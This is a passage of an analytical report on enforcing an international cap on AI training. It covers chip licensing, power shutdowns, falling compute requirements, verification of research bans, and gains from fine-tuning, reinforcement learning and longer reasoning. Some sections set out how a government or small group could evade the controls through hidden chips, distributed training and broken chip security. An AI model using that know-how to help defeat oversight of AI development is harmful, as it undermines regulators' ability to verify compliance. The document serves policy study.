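Clymer estimates that these measures could delay AI development by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. He first called it an open question whether the measures could be ready at short notice, but later added that they probably could and that he expected prototypes of some within a few months.

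Clymer is much less confident about what would happen if AI systems began inventing new training methods quickly. Limits on communication work only because today's training needs more communication than inference does, and he sees no fundamental reason that this must stay true. Scher and Thiergart have a similar worry about training that relies mostly on synthetic data, because generating the data is also inference.

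### Chips that need permission to run

Chips can also record their own work. Some of the latest AI chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. A chip could use this feature to sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually be the most precise method of checking, because with other methods inspectors have to infer what a chip is doing from the outside.

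An offline licence would go further by limiting a chip to a fixed time or number of operations. The chip would then slow down or stop until it received a new licence, which a regulator would grant only if the owner's records were in order. The chip wouldn't need a constant internet connection, and even a hidden chip would eventually stop being useful.

Governments may not want a rival to be able to shut down their data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. Alternatively, each country could issue its own licences while the other side monitored how many it issued. This would remove the foreign off switch but still give the other side most of the information.

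The larger problem is security, because a government trying to cheat would have the chips and could take them apart. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but usually not those in the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to start by putting a separate security processor beside each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof box. Over decades, however, a country might build its own chips without any of these controls.

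### Switching the chips off

If none of these checks is ready or reliable enough, governments can cut power to the chips, which prevents training regardless of the algorithm. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown by checking the building's electricity use, its backup generators and perhaps thermal images, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take less than a year to arrange.

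The chips would also stop doing the work the ban allows. Customers would lose access to existing models, and hospitals or banks with ordinary computers in the same building might lose access to them too, unless the operator had kept those computers on a separate power supply. That could be acceptable for a few weeks in an emergency, but if it were permanent, it would prevent most uses of AI as well as large training runs.

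A partial shutdown would cost less. Owners could keep some chips off until inspectors could check them, and run the rest. Many chips could stay on under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, even with fairly crude checks. But under the draft treaty's limit, almost all chips would have to stay off, because 1,000 unchecked H100s could complete a forbidden training run in 23 days.

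## Better algorithms: how they weaken a fixed limit, and whether research can be restricted

All of these checks rely on the assumption that a dangerous model needs at least a certain amount of training compute. Better algorithms and data keep lowering that amount, so a ban could work well this year and fail in ten years, even if nobody hides any chips.

### How fast the compute requirement has fallen

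The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, falling a little under threefold a year. The halving time could be as short as 5 months (a fivefold fall each year) or as long as 14 (less than twofold).

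Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single capability scale. On that scale, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raises a model's capability by 0.168 units, while better methods raise it by 0.297 units a year with no extra compute. The yearly saving in compute is therefore:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an ability some model already has fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, puts the overall rate of progress at about tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and 50-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports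 a lower rate of 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a hard science test.

The catch-up rate matters most for a scaling ban, because the worry is that someone will reach a forbidden ability while staying under the limit. But part of that rate comes from distillation. If a ban froze the frontier, developers below the limit could keep catching up with existing models, but they would have no stronger model to distill from once they had caught up.

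These numbers are all uncertain, and "several times a year" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Companies often don't publish their training compute, least of all for post-training, and models soon score so well on popular tests that the tests stop being useful. Researchers therefore sometimes fit a trend to a handful of models. Ho also concedes that the 2024 study treated all developers as having equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study's estimate.

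### What ten years would do to a fixed limit

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, a result that needs C FLOP today will need C ÷ r^t FLOP after t years. If r is 3, a result that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^24 ÷ 3^10, or about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, in ten years. One H100 running at half its peak speed could do that in about nine hours. At $2.50 per H100-hour, the cost would fall from $1.4 million to about $24, even if chips got no cheaper.

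The same calculation for other rates gives very different results. Today, the run would take one H100 about 63 years.

| Yearly fall | FLOP needed in 5 years | Time on one H100 | FLOP needed in 10 years | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 × 10^23 | 8 years | 1.7 × 10^22 | 13 months |
| 2-fold | 3.1 × 10^22 | 2 years | 9.8 × 10^20 | 23 days |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 months | 1.7 × 10^19 | 9 hours |
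| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3 days | 1.7 × 10^16 | 33 seconds |
| 10-fold | 10^19 | 6 hours | 10^14 | 0.2 seconds |

The fastest rates can't last for a decade, because they lead to the figure in the bottom right-hand corner, and a chip can't train a capable language model in a fifth of a second. Even the nine-hour figure is doubtful. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP suits a model with about 90 billion parameters, and a run of 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP suits one with fewer than 400 million. The small model would have to match the large one with 1/243 of the parameters. There must be some limit to how capable a model of that size can be, though nobody knows what it is.

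Enforcement would get harder long before the tenth year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the cluster size governments must monitor shrinks at the same rate as the compute requirement. If that requirement fell threefold a year, the draft treaty's exemption for 16 H100s would have to drop to five chips after one year and to less than one chip within three. Eventually ordinary computers would become dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

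Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would see a steady decline coming and could lower the limit in time, but a sudden drop might give them no warning. The drafters also worry about approaches other than deep learning, which might need so little computing that they would fall below any compute threshold.

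### Why a cap on scale might slow better algorithms

The ten-year calculation assumes that better methods save as much compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and the assumption looks badly wrong for the years up to 2023.

They first trained small models with and without well-known improvements, such as newer ways of representing word order, and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Together, they cut the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for the improvements they hadn't tested still left the total under 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the whole period.

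To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, and about 1/29 to reach a harder one. The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

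- Switching from LSTMs to early transformers saves 352-fold.
- Dividing compute better between model size and training data, a change known as Chinchilla scaling, saves another 3.7-fold.
- All the other improvements save 2.6-fold.

Together these come to about 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparently steady progress probably came from two discoveries whose benefits grew as companies used more compute.

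*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference with two simple models. Let C be a model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is C = A × T, so a better algorithm always helps. The extreme alternative is:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, a better algorithm helps only while A is smaller than T. If a ban fixed T, capability would stop rising at T², however much algorithms improved. The truth presumably lies between the two models, but the closer it is to the second, the more durable a cap on compute would be.

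A cap might also keep researchers from noticing good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits appear only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, or even perform worse. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if most improvements depend on scale, a cap on training runs will stay effective for longer than people thought, and there is less need for a ban on research. Forethought calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with about every 7 months in practice. Nearly all of the progress at 10^18 FLOP would have come from the switch to transformers, and without another such discovery the rate would be much lower. The calculation uses figures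 that appear to come from an earlier version of the Gundlach study.

But even a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 13 months is too fast for a permanent limit. Over ten years, efficiency would grow by a factor of 600, so training that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 1.7 × 10^21. The draft treaty's 16 exempt chips could complete that in two and a half days.

There are also good reasons not to rely too heavily on the study by Gundlach and colleagues. The largest networks in these comparisons had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. Ho describes the method as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most recent progress, or the reinforcement learning used in newer models. Whatever the cause, models have improved even with the same amount of training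 compute. In one comparison that Ho cites, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, although both were trained with the same amount of compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the pattern. Perhaps researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because companies were increasing compute and had use for such algorithms. Under a cap, every company would want its best people to get more out of 10^24 FLOP, and they might find savings that nobody looked for while compute was plentiful. AI companies have never worked under a cap, so there is no historical evidence on this.

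### How governments could check a ban on research

The draft treaty would restrict research as well as compute. It would forbid work that advances frontier AI or makes the treaty harder to enforce, but would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Training runs in the monitored tier could use only approved methods. The drafters describe restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to stop the compute needed for frontier AI from falling.

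In June 2026, Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's first author, published *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The paper lists 28 mechanisms, in four groups, that governments could use to check compliance.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | Research leaves few physical traces |
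| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review before publication | People who never declare themselves escape |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, screening requests to models | Undeclared chips escape |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for weights, algorithms and data | Delays cheating but doesn't reveal it |

Several mechanisms have working precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. A less encouraging precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. That country has no right to refuse, but no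 member has ever demanded one.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most likely to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he favours software that would read a company's code and alert human inspectors only when something looked wrong. He also sees value in reviewing the training methods used on monitored chips. Someone might secretly discover a better method on a few chips, but they would need a much larger cluster to get the most out of it. Inspectors who checked large training runs for unfamiliar methods could stop the project at that stage. This would work best if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because the most valuable methods would then be those that need the most compute.

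A research ban would also be easier to enforce because few people have the right skills. Scher puts their number at tens of thousands, although counting every software engineer would raise it to tens of millions. Most researchers would probably obey the law, and investors would leave the field. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

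If Scher's guess is right and progress slows in proportion to effort, ten years of research at 10% of the old effort would achieve what one year does now. The compute requirement would fall from 10^24 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^23, and a limit could last a long time at that rate with occasional adjustments. But progress may slow by less than that, since the people who carried on would probably include the most determined, and a government might be paying them. Rahman assumed, in the model of secret training discussed earlier, that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under a treaty. A result that needs 10^24 FLOP today would then need 1.7 × 10^22 after ten years, and 16 H100s could finish it in 25 days.

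### Why small experiments escape

Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett, another of the treaty's drafters, examined the new methods that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half came from work that used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s could perform in about three days. The draft treaty lets anyone own twice as many chips without reporting them, and it begins to require approval only at ten times as much compute. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

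So a treaty that policed only chips would leave roughly half of this kind of work unrestricted, though it would still hinder it. Scher cites experienced developers who say that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail at larger scale. A researcher with eight chips might have ten promising ideas and no way to tell which one was worth pursuing.

It is also hard to decide which research to forbid, and Scher deliberately leaves this open. A FLOP limit can be stated as a number, but a research ban has to separate frontier AI from the rest of computer science, and a faster training method for weather models might work just as well for language models. Scher suggests that researchers could register their plans in advance, but acknowledges that it is hard to predict where a project will lead. A broad definition would criminalise a lot of harmless work, while under a narrow one people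 could do much of the forbidden research under another name.

### When AI systems do the research

Scher's figure of tens of thousands counts only people, but AI does a growing share of the work. The best public evidence for this is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the source of the twofold speed-up mentioned earlier. According to the findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was as low as 1.3-fold or as high as threefold. Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

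METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Most of this came from models assisting human researchers rather than working alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. If it is accurate, most of the extra output evidently did not lead to better models, since the models improved only about twice as fast.

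METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is weaker evidence against a scaling ban than it may seem, because compute could still have mattered without growing faster, and Anthropic had far more chips for experiments than most researchers have. METR's findings therefore don't show how quickly AI could improve algorithms under a cap. They do suggest that existing models can speed up the search for better algorithms, and a ban that covers only training would still allow people to use those models.

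AI systems that do research would be much harder to police than human researchers. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run copies, without the risk that a human researcher would resign or tell a friend about the work. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher expects that once models are good enough at research, a secret project will no longer need rare experts, as it does today, but only compute.

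Enforcement would get easier in one respect, though, because few people would object to reading everything a model writes as strongly as they would to reading everything a scientist writes, which is a serious invasion of privacy. Companies already screen requests to their models for other forbidden uses, and could screen for AI research too. Governments could also require monitored chips to run only approved models, though Scher notes that the closest precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor record. Neither measure would work on chips that inspectors didn't know about.

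The draft treaty was meant to stop AI development before models could substantially automate it. It warns that after that point, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would take more invasive measures. METR's assessment suggests that this warning already partly applies. A government that signed a scaling ban today and wanted it to last would probably have to regulate the use of existing models too.

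There may still be bottlenecks. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that under its extreme model, a leap in algorithms would achieve little until someone had the compute to exploit it. METR, however, saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, though it was not confident of this.

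Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision, writing that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). An international inspectorate would face the same conflict at every company it visited, because the evidence that a company was obeying a research ban would often include the methods the ban was meant to contain.

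### Secrecy orders, nuclear data and published code

American law already restricts some kinds of knowledge. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication of a patent application that affects national security. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default, a doctrine known as "born secret". Scher cites both as precedents. The closest international example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. It added "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013.

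These precedents would have to be extended considerably to cover AI research. Patent secrecy would miss researchers who publish a method without applying for a patent. Nuclear secrecy has never been the only barrier to building a bomb, which also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, both scarce and hard to make. Someone who learns a better training method needs only chips, and needs fewer of them as the method improves.

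The courts have made it difficult to suppress information, even about weapons. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper published similar material.

The First Amendment also gives computer code some protection. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption code abroad. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the code was protected speech and the licensing system unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted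 that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection.

These cases don't settle whether Congress could ban the publication of a training method, but they suggest that the government would have to show a serious and specific danger. That is hard to do for an idea whose effects depend on what other people build with it. A treaty wouldn't remove the problem, because it can't override the US Constitution. The government could probably ban unlicensed experiments on large clusters more easily, since running a computer is less obviously speech. But such a rule would be least able to reach small experiments like those in Barnett's study.

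Countries with weaker speech protections could restrict publication more easily. That could make a treaty lopsided, because an American researcher might be free to publish a method that a Chinese researcher would go to prison for sharing.

### Whether to hide better algorithms or publish them

People who want to slow AI down disagree about whether secrecy would help. Scher's list includes keeping today's algorithms and data inside the companies that have them. If those companies stopped publishing and prevented leaks, everyone else would have to rely on what the open-source community knew, which Scher estimates is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Supporters of stricter secrecy point out that AI has advanced largely because researchers shared their discoveries. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their products on it.

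Plan A, written by the AI Futures Project, takes the opposite view. It calls for "total research transparency", under which the United States and China would let each other see all their AI research and much of it would become public. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this central to the plan. The AI Futures Project thinks algorithms would leak anyway, and would rather every government knew what is possible and independent scientists could check companies' safety claims. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises other parts of the plan but agrees on this point, arguing that people can't understand where AI is heading without open and reproducible research.

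A secret project could read the published research too. Plan A accepts this drawback, but tries to reduce it by steering companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks, or methods that work only with a great deal of compute. It would also let monitored companies keep increasing their training runs, from about 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, so a secret project with a few thousand chips would fall further behind.

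Plan A is meant to slow the discovery of better algorithms while compute grows. Forethought argues that these goals conflict, because larger experiments make it easier to notice improvements that depend on scale. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, and someone would soon find it by chance.

Secrecy is more valuable under a permanent cap than under Plan A if there are methods for improving AI that work on a few chips. Monitored companies could not pull ahead by training larger models, so publishing such a method would bring secret projects closer to them and small, legal training runs closer to the forbidden level of ability. If nearly all the important improvements need large training runs, publishing them does little harm, because the people most likely to misuse them won't have the chips.

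Secrecy also does more harm the longer it lasts. Suppose a government laboratory discovered a way to train a dangerous model on 16 chips. Publishing the method would alert inspectors everywhere that the limit had failed, but it would also alert everyone who wanted to get around it. If the laboratory kept the method secret, other governments would go on enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP without knowing that it no longer protected them.

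## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A ban on large training runs would leave existing models in place, and developers can make those models much more capable without another large run. They can fine-tune a model on chosen data, use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, or let the model use more computing power on each question.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare such gains. If an improved model trained with C FLOP performs as well as an unimproved one trained with C′ FLOP, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ ÷ C. A gain of 5 means the improvement raised performance as much as using five times the training compute would have.

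| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | Over 67 on hard maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote and solved | Over 22 on coding | About 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 on following instructions | About 0.3% | Unchanged |
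| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Making 1,000 times as many attempts | Over 100 on coding | None | 1,000 times |

Most of the techniques they examined had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But they worked from other researchers' published scores, and each gain applies only to particular tests. The fine-tuning behind the figure of 3,900 did not improve performance on many other language tasks, whereas more pre-training tends to help with nearly everything. So multiplying a model's training compute by one of these numbers does not give its true size.

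### Fine-tuning on chosen data

Fine-tuning produces new weights that make a model better at the kind of work shown in the chosen examples. The computing required varies enormously. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, was fine-tuned on about 6 million explanations written by larger models. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 200 hours on 20 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and that Orca then roughly matched the ChatGPT of the time on a broad range of tests. Sixteen H100s could do the same job in about three days.

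A job that small leaves almost no trace. It might appear as a modest cloud bill, or as a few days' work on a machine that the draft treaty wouldn't require anyone to register. An inspector could find the much larger science-paper job in the table, which used 1,024 of Google's AI chips for 29 days.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning requires problems and a way to grade attempts at them, but no example answers to copy. A program checks whether each attempt gives the right number or passes its tests, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which each batch had 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. The method compared each attempt's score with the average score for that problem.

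DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early example built on DeepSeek-V3, took 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of the compute used to pre-train V3. That is about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure what further reinforcement learning achieves. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

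R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling depends on the model's size and the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, so later methods may raise a ceiling that researchers measure this year.

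*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most developers run out of compute before they reach the plateau. It also finds that forecasts from a partly finished run are reliable up to about twice that run's compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. A regulator therefore couldn't predict with much confidence what a run ten times larger would produce.

The coding company Cursor provides the clearest public example of how far post-training can take someone else's model. It started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, trained it further on code and then applied reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives these scores:

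| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

Cursor built the first test from its own engineers' work, so it probably overstates the ability of a model that Cursor trained for exactly that work. On the third test, Moonshot itself reported 73.0 for Kimi, which would leave hardly any gain. Even so, a company that had not pre-trained a large model got close to OpenAI's best coding performance of the time.

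A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That base model, Kimi, uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, the base took about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Cursor's further training added about 8.5 × 10^24, which is 85 times the draft treaty's limit on post-training.

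How a run is spread across sites matters as much as its size. Cursor used AI chips in three regions, and a separate company, Fireworks AI, generated the model's attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, Cursor sent those clusters only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model and travelled through ordinary cloud storage. An inspector at one of the Fireworks clusters would have seen chips answering coding questions. Cursor had nothing to hide, but its setup was much the same as the one Clymer feared a cheat would use to get around limits on communication.

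### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

The third method, longer reasoning, changes no weights. The user lets the model use more computation on a question and gets a better answer. The model can produce one long chain of reasoning, or make many separate attempts from which a program or another model picks the best. Either way, this is ordinary inference and produces no new model for anyone to find.

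Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for converting this extra computing into training compute. Multiplying inference by ten is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times its normal inference:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

So the model would perform like one trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26, FLOP, which is roughly the size of Grok 4's training run. Ord rounds this up to 10^27. The studies behind the rule give values from 0.5 to 1 in place of 0.7, so the answer could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

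Whether longer reasoning is cheaper than training a larger model depends on how many questions the user asks. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have about 90 billion parameters and use about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP for a normal answer of 1,000 tokens. An answer using ten thousand times as much compute would take 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or an hour on one H100 at half speed. At $2.50 per H100-hour, a thousand hard questions would cost $2,500, while training the larger model would cost about $830 million. The user would have to ask more than 300 million questions before the larger model became cheaper.

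These figures are optimistic, because chips often run below half speed when they generate text. Even so, they show that unregistered chips would help a small group more than a large company. A small group with a few important problems could get by with 16 of them, which would answer one question every four minutes. A company with a million such questions a day would need over 40,000 H100s, and the location of its data centre would be widely known.

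The trade also has limits. It works best when someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or when a task has many steps. Ord warns that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, and that a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to use 100,000 times its normal inference. More capable models can use more inference before returns level off, according to *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks*, so a weak model doesn't become a strong one even with unlimited time.

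### Whether reinforcement learning is running out

In a later essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the two newer uses of compute, inference and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts suggest that 100 times as much inference compute raises a model's score on a hard mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, but that the same improvement takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Combining this with the older estimates, Ord calculates that matching the gain from 100 times more pre-training would require a million times more reinforcement learning.

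Companies could accept such poor returns while reinforcement learning used about 1% of training compute. By July 2025, however, xAI's own chart suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Increasing reinforcement learning compute another tenfold from that level would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that gains from reinforcement learning that required little extra total compute were nearly over.

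If Ord is right, a scaling ban becomes easier to defend, since further progress by this route would need runs large enough for inspectors to find. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate rests on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts. It adds that in the study by Khatri and colleagues, a better method had more than twice the slope of a widely used one, although that study used far less compute than OpenAI does.

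The second objection is more serious, since a ban would encourage better methods. Cursor's results also came after Ord's essay. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reported another substantial improvement from the same Kimi base, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. The resulting model came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

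### How far the base model limits later gains

Supporters of a cap on pre-training can reasonably reply that if post-training and long reasoning only bring out abilities a model already has, then freezing the base models will eventually halt progress in everything built on them.

Researchers test the idea with a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses it to distinguish gains in efficiency, where training makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, from gains in capability, where the model solves problems that the base model never would, however many times it tried.

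Much of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more efficient at finding answers they could already reach. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before the training, the model solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, but it solved all 29 at least once within 64 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting the answers of Qwen3, a Chinese model, with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain without the training.

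*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard reinforcement learning might stall. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, there is no success to reinforce, so it learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can move this limit. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites another study, ProRL, in which long training apparently let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. Cursor likewise found that its model's best result over several attempts rose along with its average, which shouldn't happen if training only makes the model favour answers it could already find.

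These results conflict less than they seem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the edge of its ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training, and that gains on checkable problems carry over only weakly to general questions. There is probably a limit to what reinforcement learning can add, but nobody can yet quantify it.

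The distinction also matters less for safety than for science. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 23.5% of the time will complete the task about once in two million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete the task 60% of the time. By the strict definition, the training has added nothing new, but it has turned a model that was useless to a criminal into a useful one.

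What companies have done may be the best guide to where the bound lies. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. SemiAnalysis is an outside firm, but if its account is right, a cap on pre-training in 2024 would have stopped none of those models.

Companies have since gone back to larger runs. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has fixed its problems with pre-training. Cursor had done very well with another company's base model but evidently still wanted a bigger one. It found in tests on a smaller model that a better base led to better results from reinforcement learning, and in May it announced a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times as much total compute. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*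 (2026) reports that Cursor helped to train Grok 4.5, which came out in July, on tens of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips, and described it as its most powerful model yet.

A cap on base models would therefore slow progress and might stop it, but only after years of further gains. It would also have to start from the models that exist when it takes effect, which are much stronger than GPT-4o.

Ord describes one way the bound could be loose. A developer could let a model think for a long time, train it to give the resulting answers immediately, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, starting from nothing. After 40 days it played at the level of a human professional without searching ahead, and far above any human when it searched. Go has clear rules and a definite winner, and Ord doesn't claim that the method will work as well for language models.

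### What each kind of cap would reach

A cap on pre-training alone would leave all three methods legal. A cap on post-training at the draft treaty's level would forbid a run like Cursor's, which inspectors would have a fair chance of finding, and would narrowly forbid one like DeepSeek's. Orca's fine-tuning would remain legal because it used a fiftieth of the allowance. Lowering the cap enough to forbid it would make little difference, because nobody could find the violators.

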